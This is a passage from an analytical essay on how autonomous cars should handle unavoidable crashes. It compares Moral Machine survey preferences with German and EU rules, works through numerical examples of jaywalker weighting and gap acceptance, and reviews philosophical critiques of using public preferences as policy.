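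Both requirements became law. Licences depend on them under an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026. The licensing authority must withdraw a licence if the cars no longer meet the requirements, and it can demand access to the manufacturer's software and algorithms to check.

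EU law contains almost the same ban. Regulation 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. In its original text, the driving system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to life is unavoidable. The system also must not rank lives outside the vehicle below lives inside it. The regulation remains in force, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026.

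Other authorities have set more general standards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, and the draft published in June 2026 does not rank victims. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) cites a principle from the United Nations body for vehicle rules that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". The paper also lists California, Nevada and Arizona among the places with their own legislation, but mentions no rule there on choosing between victims.

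No regulator is known to have adopted crash preferences collected from the public, and the Moral Machine's creators did not ask for this. In 2020, Awad and colleagues wrote that it might be too early to make rules on such dilemmas, but that it was the right time to collect citizens' preferences. Germany passed its autonomous driving law the following year.

### Where the law and the answers disagree

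The table compares the Moral Machine's worldwide preferences with the German rules and the original text of the EU regulation.

| Visitors preferred to spare | German and EU rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Human life has the highest priority | Agreement |
| More lives over fewer | The Commission left this open, and neither the act nor the regulation has an explicit rule | Undecided |
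| The young over the elderly | No weighting by personal characteristics | Conflict |
| Women, the fit and people of high status | No weighting by personal characteristics | Conflict |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | Unclear whether obeying the law is a personal characteristic | Undecided |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Lives outside the car must not rank below lives inside | Compatible |

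The conflict over age matters most, because sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues write that Rule 9 "clearly clashes" with this preference. It is less certain how far the German public disagrees with the rule, because survey answers about age depend heavily on the options offered. The law probably reflects what people want on gender, fitness and status better than the website's forced choices do.

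Germany's law therefore conflicts with the norm that people there express when asked, and a car cannot follow both. Manufacturers have to obey the law.

Laws can also carry norms from one society to another. Kriebitz and colleagues expected the German act to influence EU regulation, and the EU adopted nearly identical wording later in 2022. That wording applies in France, whose respondents belong to the Moral Machine cluster with the strongest preference for the young. If their answers reflect French public opinion, the EU rule differs more from public opinion in France than in Germany, and this mismatch comes from legislation instead of a website.

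Under the same EUR-Lex text, a car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should account for how vulnerable road users are. A pedestrian is clearly more vulnerable than someone in a truck. A small child may also be more likely than an adult to die in the same collision, but a car that gave the child extra protection for this reason might be weighting people by age. The regulation does not settle which clause would prevail.

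Kriebitz and colleagues find similar gaps in the German act, which they consider less detailed than the Commission's code. The act does not define personal characteristics or make clear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone who obeys the law. They argue that public authorities should close these gaps instead of leaving them to companies. Lütge, one of Kriebitz's co-authors, was a member of the Commission.

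### The predicted backlash

Awad and colleagues warned in 2018 that policymakers who gave children no special status would have to handle a strong backlash that "will inevitably occur the day an AV sacrifices children". They did not test this prediction, and the Moral Machine collected only moral judgments.

In the best-known surveys on acceptance, by Bonnefon and colleagues, many people would not buy the kind of car they considered most moral. People can therefore reject a car that follows their own norms. The surveys also can't show how people would respond to a car that ignored pedestrians' ages, since that rule does not put the buyer at any particular disadvantage. Someone who wants cars to spare children might ride in such a car every day without thinking about the issue.

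Critics had worried that showing people crash dilemmas would frighten them away from the technology. Awad and colleagues surveyed people and found no statistical evidence of this. They concluded that people may dislike particular solutions but do not react badly to the problem itself. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants a public debate, but it isn't evidence of how people would react to a real death, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none.

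Blame may also depend on the manoeuvre. In the experiments by Meder and colleagues, a bad outcome affected people's opinion of swerving more than their opinion of braking in lane. A car that braked and killed a child might therefore attract less blame than one that swerved and killed her, even if both ignored her age. The experiments did not measure whether participants would stop using the cars.

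A backlash over norms also requires the public to know that the car had an alternative. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to record when it begins an emergency manoeuvre and when it detects a collision, but not which manoeuvres the software rejected. An investigator may be able to work those out from the software, but the first news reports would probably say only that a driverless car had killed a child.

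People would be angry about a child's death whatever rule the car followed. To find out how much the crash rule adds to that anger, researchers could give random groups the same report of a child's death and vary only the explanation. One group would learn that the car ignored age, and another that it tried to favour children but could not do so safely. If both groups lost equal trust in the car, the child's death would explain the reaction, not the norm mismatch.

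The backlash is a reasonable prediction, but there is little direct evidence for it so far, too little to call it inevitable. A company would still be unwise to ignore it, since public tolerance matters a great deal to a fleet of robotaxis.

### A strict car where people cross against the light

The effect on pedestrians depends on their behaviour as well as their beliefs. The Moral Machine's respondents generally favoured people who crossed legally, and an engineer could apply that preference by designing a car to give jaywalkers less protection. When such a car has to pass between two pedestrians, it might keep further away from the one with the green light.

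In this example, whose numbers are invented, a neutral car imposes a risk of 1 unit on a pedestrian each time she crosses in front of it. The strict car reduces this to 0.9 for legal crossings and raises it to 1.5 for illegal ones. Its makers develop it in a city where 5% of crossings are illegal, then send it to a city where 50% are.

| | City where people obey the rules | City where people often do not |
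|---|---|---|
| Illegal crossings | 5% | 50% |
| Average risk from the neutral car | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average risk from the strict car | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.93 | 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 1.5 = 1.20 |
| Share of the strict car's risk that falls on illegal crossings | 8% | 63% |

The same software makes pedestrians 7% safer on average in the first city and 20% less safe in the second. If the company tested the car only in the first city, it could honestly report that the strict setting had reduced pedestrian casualties.

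All the added risk falls on people who cross illegally. An individual is worse off under the strict car if more than one in six of her own crossings is illegal, since at exactly one in six her risk is unchanged (0.9 × 5/6 + 1.5 × 1/6 = 1). Someone who lives on a main road with no usable crossing nearby may have little choice but to cross illegally. If nine in ten of her crossings are illegal, her risk rises by 44%, while the risk to a neighbour who always uses the lights falls by 10%.

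This makes it hard to defend the strict car with the German Commission's vaccination argument. The Commission thought a program might be justifiable if it reduced everyone's risk equally. The strict car does not do this even in the first city, because some people there cross illegally more often than one time in six. In the second city, it fails for a large part of the population.

The example shifts risk only among pedestrians, but in other cases passengers gain. In the Moral Machine's dilemma about a car with failed brakes, a car that gives jaywalkers less weight is more likely to spare its passengers. Where many people jaywalk, this could shift risk from people who can afford a robotaxi to people who walk.

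The second city's residents may also hold a more forgiving norm about jaywalking. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of it, and Awad and colleagues argue that this limits how far other countries could adopt the part of Germany's Rule 9 that forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. A German lawyer might argue that a jaywalker has helped create the risk, while people in the second city might see her as an ordinary pedestrian.

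But the difference in norms is fairly small, since respondents in every country favoured people who crossed legally, by roughly similar margins. The share of illegal crossings differs tenfold between the two cities in the example. Most of the harm therefore comes from applying the same rule to different behaviour. It would occur even if people in both cities held the same view about jaywalkers, so a regulator who looked only at surveys of moral opinion would miss it.

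The opposite mistake does less damage in this example. If a company sent the neutral car to the first city, the average risk there would be 1.00 instead of 0.93 with the strict car, about 8% more. Sending the strict car to the second city raises the average risk there by 20%. With these numbers, a company that knows nothing about local crossing habits should choose the neutral setting.

Pedestrians might also adapt. If they learned that the cars gave jaywalkers less room, some would walk further to a crossing, and the added risk would shrink, though least for people with no crossing within walking distance.

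### Driving habits that differ every day

Most encounters between a car and a pedestrian involve no dilemma, but they still depend on shared expectations. In some cities, drivers stop for anyone waiting at a marked crossing, while in others, pedestrians wait for a gap or step out and expect traffic to slow down. A car that follows another city's norms can misjudge pedestrians many times a day.

EU regulation requires an automated vehicle to follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates. It must also adapt to the surrounding traffic when this is safe, for instance by not disrupting its flow. These duties can conflict where most drivers ignore a rule. A car that always gives way as the law requires may surprise a driver behind it who did not expect it to stop.

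Some requirements are precise enough to show what problems a mismatch would cause. The ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires an autonomous car that has to give way to keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds from whoever has priority. A manufacturer may depart from this only with a documented safety justification.

Suppose that a car needs three seconds to cross a lane of traffic. With a margin of three seconds, it has to wait for a gap of six seconds. Drivers in some other city are content with a margin of one second, so they accept a gap of four. If vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of *q* per second, the average wait for a gap of *T* seconds is

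wait = (e^(*qT*) − 1)/*q* − *T*

When a vehicle passes every three seconds on average, a local driver waits about 4 seconds to cross and the autonomous car waits about 13. When traffic doubles to one vehicle every 1.5 seconds, the waits grow to about 16 and 74 seconds. The autonomous car's caution makes it safer while crossing, but the people queuing behind it may lose patience and overtake.

The calculation shows only the delay. The delay might also cause more collisions, but that is a prediction, and the answer may differ between junctions. Conversely, a car that accepted the other city's one-second margin in Germany would normally break the rules and endanger people who expect drivers to wait.

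Safety standards can also be local. Before approving an operating area, a German authority must find that the vehicles will not endanger people significantly more than the usual traffic there. The same car could therefore meet this standard on a dangerous road but not on a quiet one. This respects local conditions, but people who already live with dangerous traffic may have to accept more risk from autonomous cars. The manufacturer's tests must separately show that the vehicle is safer than human drivers, which limits the problem somewhat.

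### One setting for each country

A car could load different rules when it crosses a border, just as its navigation system switches maps. It already needs local traffic rules, so adding local crash weights would be technically simple. Germany currently allows autonomous vehicles to drive only in approved operating areas, so the need to switch rules hardly arises there.

*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German industry association Bitkom, calls for harmonised operating approval across the EU so that services can cross borders. The more easily cars can do this, the more awkward differences in crash rules become. A passenger could lose or gain protection when crossing a border, and a visitor on foot would not know which rule an approaching car followed.

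German law already addresses part of the problem. The authorities can accept an operating licence from another European country only if that country tests vehicles to an equivalent standard, including Germany's requirements for crash decisions, so a licence for a car that favoured young people in a crash would not qualify.

A more serious objection to local settings is that local preferences may be discriminatory. Respondents in more unequal countries tended to show a stronger preference for sparing high-status people. Cars that matched each country's answers would therefore favour executives over homeless people most strongly where poor people are already worst off.

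Such a setting might not even represent local opinion, because visitors mostly chose equality on the status slider and unequal countries may have had too many high-status respondents. A government that copied its country's figure could enforce a prejudice that most residents reject.

The European rules avoid this problem by setting some norms for all countries and leaving others to each country. No approved car may weight people by personal characteristics, and every car has to follow local traffic rules. This division seems sensible, because driving conventions work best when everyone in a place shares them, while a person's claim to equal treatment does not depend on which country she is in. A country that wants cars to favour children will disagree, because the common rule forbids this.

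Even with this division, countries could still disagree about how to treat jaywalkers, how much the number of lives should count, or how far a car should go beyond giving pedestrians the same priority as passengers. Local settings are easier to defend on these points if a public authority chooses them openly and checks how they affect people on its own streets. The strict car example suggests that the authority should look at crossing habits as well as opinions.

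### If such crashes almost never happen

Engineers often reply that none of this matters because real dilemmas are rare. Awad and colleagues list the assumptions behind a typical dilemma: the car approaches a crossing at an unsafe speed, its brakes fail, it has no other way to stop, and the pedestrians stay where they are. The German Commission's Rule 5 requires designers to prevent such situations through defensive driving, better sensors and safer roads.

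A rough calculation supports the engineers on the direct effects. Suppose a complete switch to autonomous cars would cut a country's road deaths from 3,000 a year to 600. If 1% of the remaining deaths occurred in genuine dilemmas, there would be six a year. If the imported and local norms disagreed in a third of these, the mismatch would determine who died in two crashes a year. The 1% and the one-third are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for this effect to rival the others.

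Awad and colleagues reply that even one such crash could greatly damage public trust. By 2020, the few crashes involving autonomous vehicles had received far more media coverage than all other crashes in the same years. In the imaginary country, the full switch would save 2,400 lives a year, so every percentage point of driving that stays with humans means 24 more deaths a year. A public reaction that slowed the switch by one point would therefore do many times more harm than the two crashes. This reply assumes a backlash that nobody has yet measured, and it assumes that people would be angry about the car's norm rather than about the death.

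Their other reply, that normal driving involves the same conflicts in the form of small risks, is stronger. If 150 of the country's 600 remaining deaths were pedestrians, a setting that raised pedestrian risk by 20%, as the strict car did in the second city, would kill another 30 people a year. Nobody would recognise any of those deaths as the result of a moral dilemma, and someone could detect the increase only by comparing casualties under different settings in the place where the cars drive.

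## Should public preferences decide the policy at all?

A city can compare casualties to learn what a crash setting does on its streets, but not to learn which setting it ought to choose. Some critics argue that a public survey can't answer that second question either, however well researchers design it.

Public preferences could play any of three roles. They could set the policy, so that a car does whatever the combined survey answers favour. They could be one input, which officials weigh along with the law, expert advice and moral argument. Or they could serve only as a warning that people will resist a rule, whether or not their reasons are good. An objection to the first role may not apply to the last, because a prejudice can predict protests even if it is worthless as moral guidance.

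### What the researchers claim for their data

The Moral Machine's creators mostly claim the two weaker roles for public preferences. Their 2018 paper offers its strongest findings only as building blocks for discussion, and its argument about public acceptance treats preferences as a warning. In a later Behavioral Scientist essay, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team says more explicitly that it does not want officials to turn the answers directly into policy, or engineers to code them into cars.

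One of the essay's proposals is that experts could use citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker when they cannot agree. Its example is the German commission, which recommended reducing the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. A tiebreaker would give the public more power than it first seems to, because experts are most likely to be divided on the hardest questions, and the public's preferences would set the policy on those.

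The voting system belongs to the first role, because the averaged answers decide the cases left to it. Noothigattu and colleagues write that their work began when they realised the data could "automate decisions" as well as help researchers understand people. LaCroix (2022) notes in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that three researchers worked on both papers, and presents the voting system as a later step from describing preferences to prescribing behaviour. But an early version of the voting paper was the first publication to use the data.

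### Can a majority be wrong?

The philosopher John Harris wrote the angriest reply to the 2018 paper. Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attributes a four-step argument to the team:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Use this to claim popular acceptance and to reassure buyers and manufacturers.
3. Presume that the public's agreement makes the preferences morally acceptable.
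4. Conclude that programmers may let a car kill people outside it to save those inside.

The first two steps resemble the team's argument about acceptance. The third step is not in the 2018 paper and fits the voting system much better. The fourth would not follow from the data anyway, since respondents slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

Harris's central objection still holds after these corrections. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, quote him comparing the use of public preferences to decide policy with deciding whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. History supports his objection, because people once widely believed that women should be subordinate and that white people were superior, as Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial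 novel technologies*. A perfectly representative survey at the time would only have measured these prejudices more accurately.

The flat-earth comparison assumes that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks. Paulo and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute this. If moral truth depends partly on a group's beliefs and practices, the group's preferences matter directly. But a person can believe in independent moral truths and still consult the public. Savulescu and colleagues treat an intuition shared across cultures as evidence, but the intuition loses its force if someone traces it to prejudice or bias.

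Harris also appeals to the law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy to survive. Paulo and colleagues answer that legislatures can change the law, and that German law would probably excuse the sailors from punishment. They add that the sailors decided in an emergency, while a regulator writes a general rule in advance. The verdict therefore doesn't settle what that rule should be, though a constitution can still forbid some rules no matter how many people want them.

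Harris also objects that the website collected instant reactions, as if from a computer game, whereas public morality develops slowly through history, literature and personal experience. This is a good objection to the website, but not to consulting people who have had time to think.

### When survey answers stand in for ethics

LaCroix objects to using the Moral Machine as a benchmark, meaning a dataset used to score a system's performance. The closer an algorithm's choices are to the average answers, the better its score. LaCroix argues that this uses survey data as a substitute for moral facts. A car could get a perfect score by copying a mistake that most respondents made.

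LaCroix also thinks that such benchmarks misuse thought experiments. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a paper about abortion. Philosophers change one detail of such a case at a time until people's intuitions change, then look for a principle that explains the difference. They conclude only that if someone has these intuitions, then this principle explains them. LaCroix considers it a category mistake to treat the intuitions as correct answers.

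Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public acceptance is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this, but objects that researchers often present agreement with people as if it were ethical behaviour. The mislabelling could matter in practice if a manufacturer advertised a car as "ethical" because it scored well on a set of dilemmas. Takemoto comes close to the same mistake by recommending larger language models for morally serious uses based on their distance from the website's averages.

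LaCroix is right about the label but goes too far in claiming that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Many philosophers think there is a right answer to whether one person or five should die, and few people would call the choice between a child and a cat a dilemma. The objection also doesn't apply to an official who claims only that a survey measures residents' preferences. A perfect sample would make that description accurate but would not show that those preferences are right.

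### Moral choices inside the procedure

Designers often consult the public because they cannot agree on a moral theory. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that consulting the public only moves the moral decisions into the procedure, where they are harder to see. They build on the argument about standing, measurement and aggregation in a 2020 paper by Seth Baum (the Baum cited in earlier sections).

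People easily confuse *social aggregation* with *moral aggregation*. Social aggregation combines the views of different people, while moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a choice, such as the number of lives at stake and who is obeying the law. A survey can help with social aggregation, but someone still has to choose a method for moral aggregation.

Their example is software that must decide whether to remove a post containing a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it has one point in its favour, protecting children, and one against, suppressing history. Leaving it up has two points in its favour, public access and historical value, and one against, the child's dignity. If an option needs two favourable points to be acceptable, only leaving the photograph up is acceptable. If a single unfavourable point rules an option out, neither option is acceptable.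 Even if everyone agrees on all the points, the result can depend on the rule.

The voting system for cars adds up weighted considerations, which assumes that enough of one consideration can always outweigh another. Some people think certain considerations are absolute, but the website's questions did not cover this. A perfect sample would not help, because sampling determines who answers, not what the researchers ask or how they combine the answers.

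Expert committees have the same problem, since someone chooses the members, writes their questions and decides whether a majority is enough. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions openly so that others can challenge and revise them, but they do not reject social aggregation. Their argument supports transparency more than it supports leaving the decision to experts.

### Who would decide instead?

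Officials who ignored the public would need another source of moral guidance, and no moral theory is generally accepted. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on total wellbeing, would sacrifice one person to save five. Some deontologists, who think certain acts are wrong even when they produce the best result, would not. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance. An official who is free to choose among these theories can pick the one that supports what she already wanted to do.

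Experts' moral intuitions may also be no more reliable than anyone else's. Paulo and colleagues cite work by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of wording and question order on moral judgments. This is a reason to distrust philosophers' first reactions, but not necessarily their arguments. Engineers also know things about collisions that the public does not.

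Another reply is that people have a claim to a say in risks that others impose on them. This is hard to deny for pedestrians, but it does not show that a survey should decide the policy. Savulescu and colleagues note that even an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. They count public support as a reason for a policy, which other reasons can outweigh. They also reject letting each owner program their own car, because owners would protect themselves and their families at everyone else's expense.

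*Public reason*, an approach associated with the philosopher John Rawls, doesn't require choosing one moral theory. It requires governments to justify binding rules with reasons that people with different moral outlooks could reasonably accept. For example, a government might justify a rule on the grounds that it reduces everyone's risk. But the fact that most people would rather save executives gives a homeless person no reason to accept a rule that favors executives.

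The Moral Machine records people's preferences but not their reasons, so even unanimous answers could not show that a rule passes this test. Widespread rejection of a rule would at least suggest that it might fail. Paulo and colleagues mention several philosophers who similarly favour a political solution over a moral one, because people's moral preferences are so diverse and likely to remain so.

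### Screening preferences and testing them

Savulescu and colleagues propose a middle position that gives the public's answers limited influence. They adapt Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Their version, *collective reflective equilibrium*, starts from the public's judgments.

First, researchers screen the answers by discarding preferences that change with irrelevant details of wording or order, giving respondents time and information, and checking that the data represent the whole population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what people do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. For crash decisions, behaviour could be a worse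 guide than survey answers, because a driver reacting in a split second has no time to deliberate.

Officials, ethicists and other deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories. There is a strong case for letting a preference shape policy if most theories support it, and no case if most reject it, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues offer no formula for cases where the theories are divided, but they say a popular policy may then be legitimate though only partly justified.

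One approach tests the public preferences found by the Moral Machine against utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism. The Kantian view demands equal respect for everyone's dignity, while contractualism asks what rule people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the crash. In a trolley case with five people on one track and one on the other, someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a 5/6 chance of surviving under a rule that saves the five, but only 1/2 with a coin toss. Contractualism therefore supports the public's preference for saving more lives, as does utilitarianism. None of the three theories supports favouring women, so on this approach that preference should have no influence.

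However, their screening of the Moral Machine data is too lenient. They argue that the size of the sample eases worries about self-selection because it includes thousands of people from underrepresented groups, but those people also chose to take part. They also think framing effects are limited because respondents answered similarly whether they relied on pictures or text. That comparison does not test the effect of offering only two options, which was large in Bigman and Gray's surveys.

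### Working through age

The preference for sparing the young only partly passes the screening. It held up when people used the website's sliders, but weakened when other surveys included equal treatment as an option. This section nonetheless assumes that it passes.

Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, compares a 20-year-old who will live about 60 more years with a 60-year-old who will live about 20 more. A utilitarian would save the 20-year-old, who has more life ahead. A contractualist who imagines having an equal chance of being either person would also choose a rule that saves the younger one, because it gives her an average of 30 more years (0.5 × 60), compared with 10 under a rule that saves the older one and 20 under a coin toss. A Kantian would treat the two people equally, as the German code does.

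Two of the three theories agree with the public, but Savulescu and colleagues suggest considering age only when the difference is large. In an earlier survey about intensive care, respondents tended to favour a coin toss when two patients' life expectancies were close. A car might therefore spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but not over a 20-year-old.

Other principles could also justify favouring the young, and they lead to different rules. Harris himself proposed the "fair innings" argument, under which everyone has an equal claim to life until about 70 and a weaker claim afterwards. Savulescu also considers the ideas that people who have lived less deserve more life, and that death is worst for those who have invested most in plans they have not yet fulfilled, who are probably in their thirties or forties. The table applies each principle to four choices.

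| Reason for favouring someone | 35 or 80 | 20 or 60 | Baby or 35 | 35 or 50, each with 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More years ahead | 35 | 20 | Baby | Equal |
| Fair innings until 70 | 35 | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Less life so far | 35 | 20 | Baby | 35 |
| More invested in unfulfilled plans | 35 | Close | 35 | 35 |

The four principles agree only on the first choice. Moral Machine respondents spared babies more than any other character, which fits some of these principles but not others. "Spare the young" is therefore too vague to be a policy, even for people who accept it.

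Counting theories also creates a problem. Someone who has an equal chance of being anyone, and who wants to live as many years as possible, will choose the rule that gives the highest average years of life. For a fixed group of people, that rule also produces the highest total, which is what a simple utilitarian wants. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which people's choices behind this "veil of ignorance" were often close to utilitarian ones.

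The two theories therefore do not provide independent support. If they count as one, they tie with the Kantian view on age. Savulescu acknowledges that a complete exercise would use more than three theories, and that nobody has yet worked out exactly when to revise a theory and when to revise an intuition. Whoever chooses the theories can influence the outcome, which is the kind of hidden choice that Kevin Baum and Slavkovik describe.

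### Working through social status

Savulescu and colleagues' method also works for social status, though they do not apply it there. The preference for high-status people fails the screening because most visitors chose equality on the website's status slider. A Kantian would also reject the preference.

The other two theories reject it less clearly than one might expect. Suppose an executive and a homeless person are the same age, but the executive will live 40 more years and the homeless person, who is in poor health, only 25. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being either person, can expect an average of 20 more years under a rule that saves the executive and 12.5 under a rule that saves the homeless person, so the reasoning that favoured the young also favours the executive.

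A defender of equality could reply that the homeless person's shorter life expectancy may be a result of injustice, which seems a poor reason to disadvantage him again. He has also had less of what makes life good, which supports saving him if people who have had less deserve more. Savulescu mentions prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The homeless person's 25 years would outweigh the executive's 40 if each of his years counted for more than 1.6 times as much. A utilitarian could also count the fear and resentment that such a rule would cause.

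The screening therefore does more than the theories to exclude preferences based on social status. That is reassuring only as long as people reject those preferences when they can. If a society still wanted cars to favour executives after careful reflection, simple versions of utilitarianism and contractualism might not rule that out, but a ban on weighting people by personal characteristics, like Germany's, would.

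### What happens when citizens have time to discuss

Collective reflective equilibrium can also include citizens' juries, in which small groups learn about an issue and discuss it before officials decide. This deliberation answers Harris's complaint about instant reactions. Governments have already organised similar discussions about driverless vehicles.

Stilgoe helped design and run a British public dialogue on autonomous vehicles, which he calls the world's first large-scale, in-depth dialogue on the subject. According to the UK government's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, the organisers surveyed participants before an introductory evening workshop. At a full-day workshop, participants then experienced the technology and discussed the limits of what they would accept. They spent another half day on barriers and solutions. The UK government's later *Great self driving exploration*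 took place in rural Alnwick, the town of Taunton and the city of Manchester.

Some events are much shorter. Involve's *Citizens' Conversation on Driverless Vehicles* describes a single day of discussions that Greater Manchester's transport authority held in October 2019. Participants talked in small groups with an impartial facilitator and then made recommendations, so they advised the authority rather than deciding policy. The OECD found that citizens' juries last 4.1 days on average, spread over five weeks.

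*Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports on the widest exercise, which involved discussions with 945 citizens in 15 cities across North America, Europe and Asia. Participants preferred to see the technology introduced as public transport, and in every city they trusted national governments most to lead its development.

These conclusions concern how to introduce the technology, not whom a car should spare, but they bear on who should make the rules. A person can have an opinion about a crash dilemma and still want the government to decide, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas gave visitors no way to express that preference. However, someone who trusts a government to lead may also want it to consult the public first.

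Organisers can also consult people for the wrong reason. *Rejecting acceptance*, which draws on two large public dialogues, criticises the assumption that telling people more about self-driving vehicles will lead them to accept and then adopt the technology. It argues that this treats people as users instead of citizens. The danger is greatest when officials consult people only to anticipate resistance, because they may then use the discussion to promote a decision they have already made.

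### A hundred people or two million volunteers

A panel's claim to represent the public depends on how organisers choose its members. Typically, they send invitations to random addresses, then select from the people who accept so that the panel matches the population in age, gender and similar characteristics.

If the public is evenly divided on a rule, the typical error in a truly random panel of 100 people is 5 percentage points, slightly less than the 6-point error of the 448,125 volunteers in the earlier example.

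But people can refuse an invitation. In an evenly split population, if 4% of the rule's supporters and 3% of its opponents accept, supporters make up 4/7, or 57%, of those available. Selecting for age and gender may not correct this. Organisers have an advantage over a website because they can ask everyone who accepts about their attitude to driverless cars and choose a balanced group. Payment can also attract people with little interest in the subject, and the OECD reports that a clear commitment from decision-makers helps raise response rates.

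Small panels can miss small groups. If 2% of residents are blind, a random panel of 100 has a 13% chance of including no blind people (0.98¹⁰⁰). Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but then they have to decide which groups need them.

Discussion also makes members' opinions less independent. Suppose 100 people sit at ten tables of ten, and the correlation between final opinions at the same table is 0.2. By a standard formula, their votes are then about as informative as those of 100/(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36 people who decided separately. One persuasive speaker or a biased briefing could move the result further.

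A carefully selected panel is probably a better source of moral input than millions of volunteers. Its members can ask questions, reject both options and explain their reasons, and organisers know whom they invited. The volunteers' data are better for detecting how each of many crash details affects people's judgments, since a panel of a hundred people could not answer enough dilemmas to separate all the effects.

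A panel is less useful for predicting resistance. Its members learn things that most residents don't know, so their conclusions indicate what the public might think after the same discussion. Someone who reads about a child's death in the news will not have spent four days discussing crash rules. To anticipate that person's reaction, officials would need a representative survey of people who have not taken part in a panel, including those whose reasons a panel would reject.
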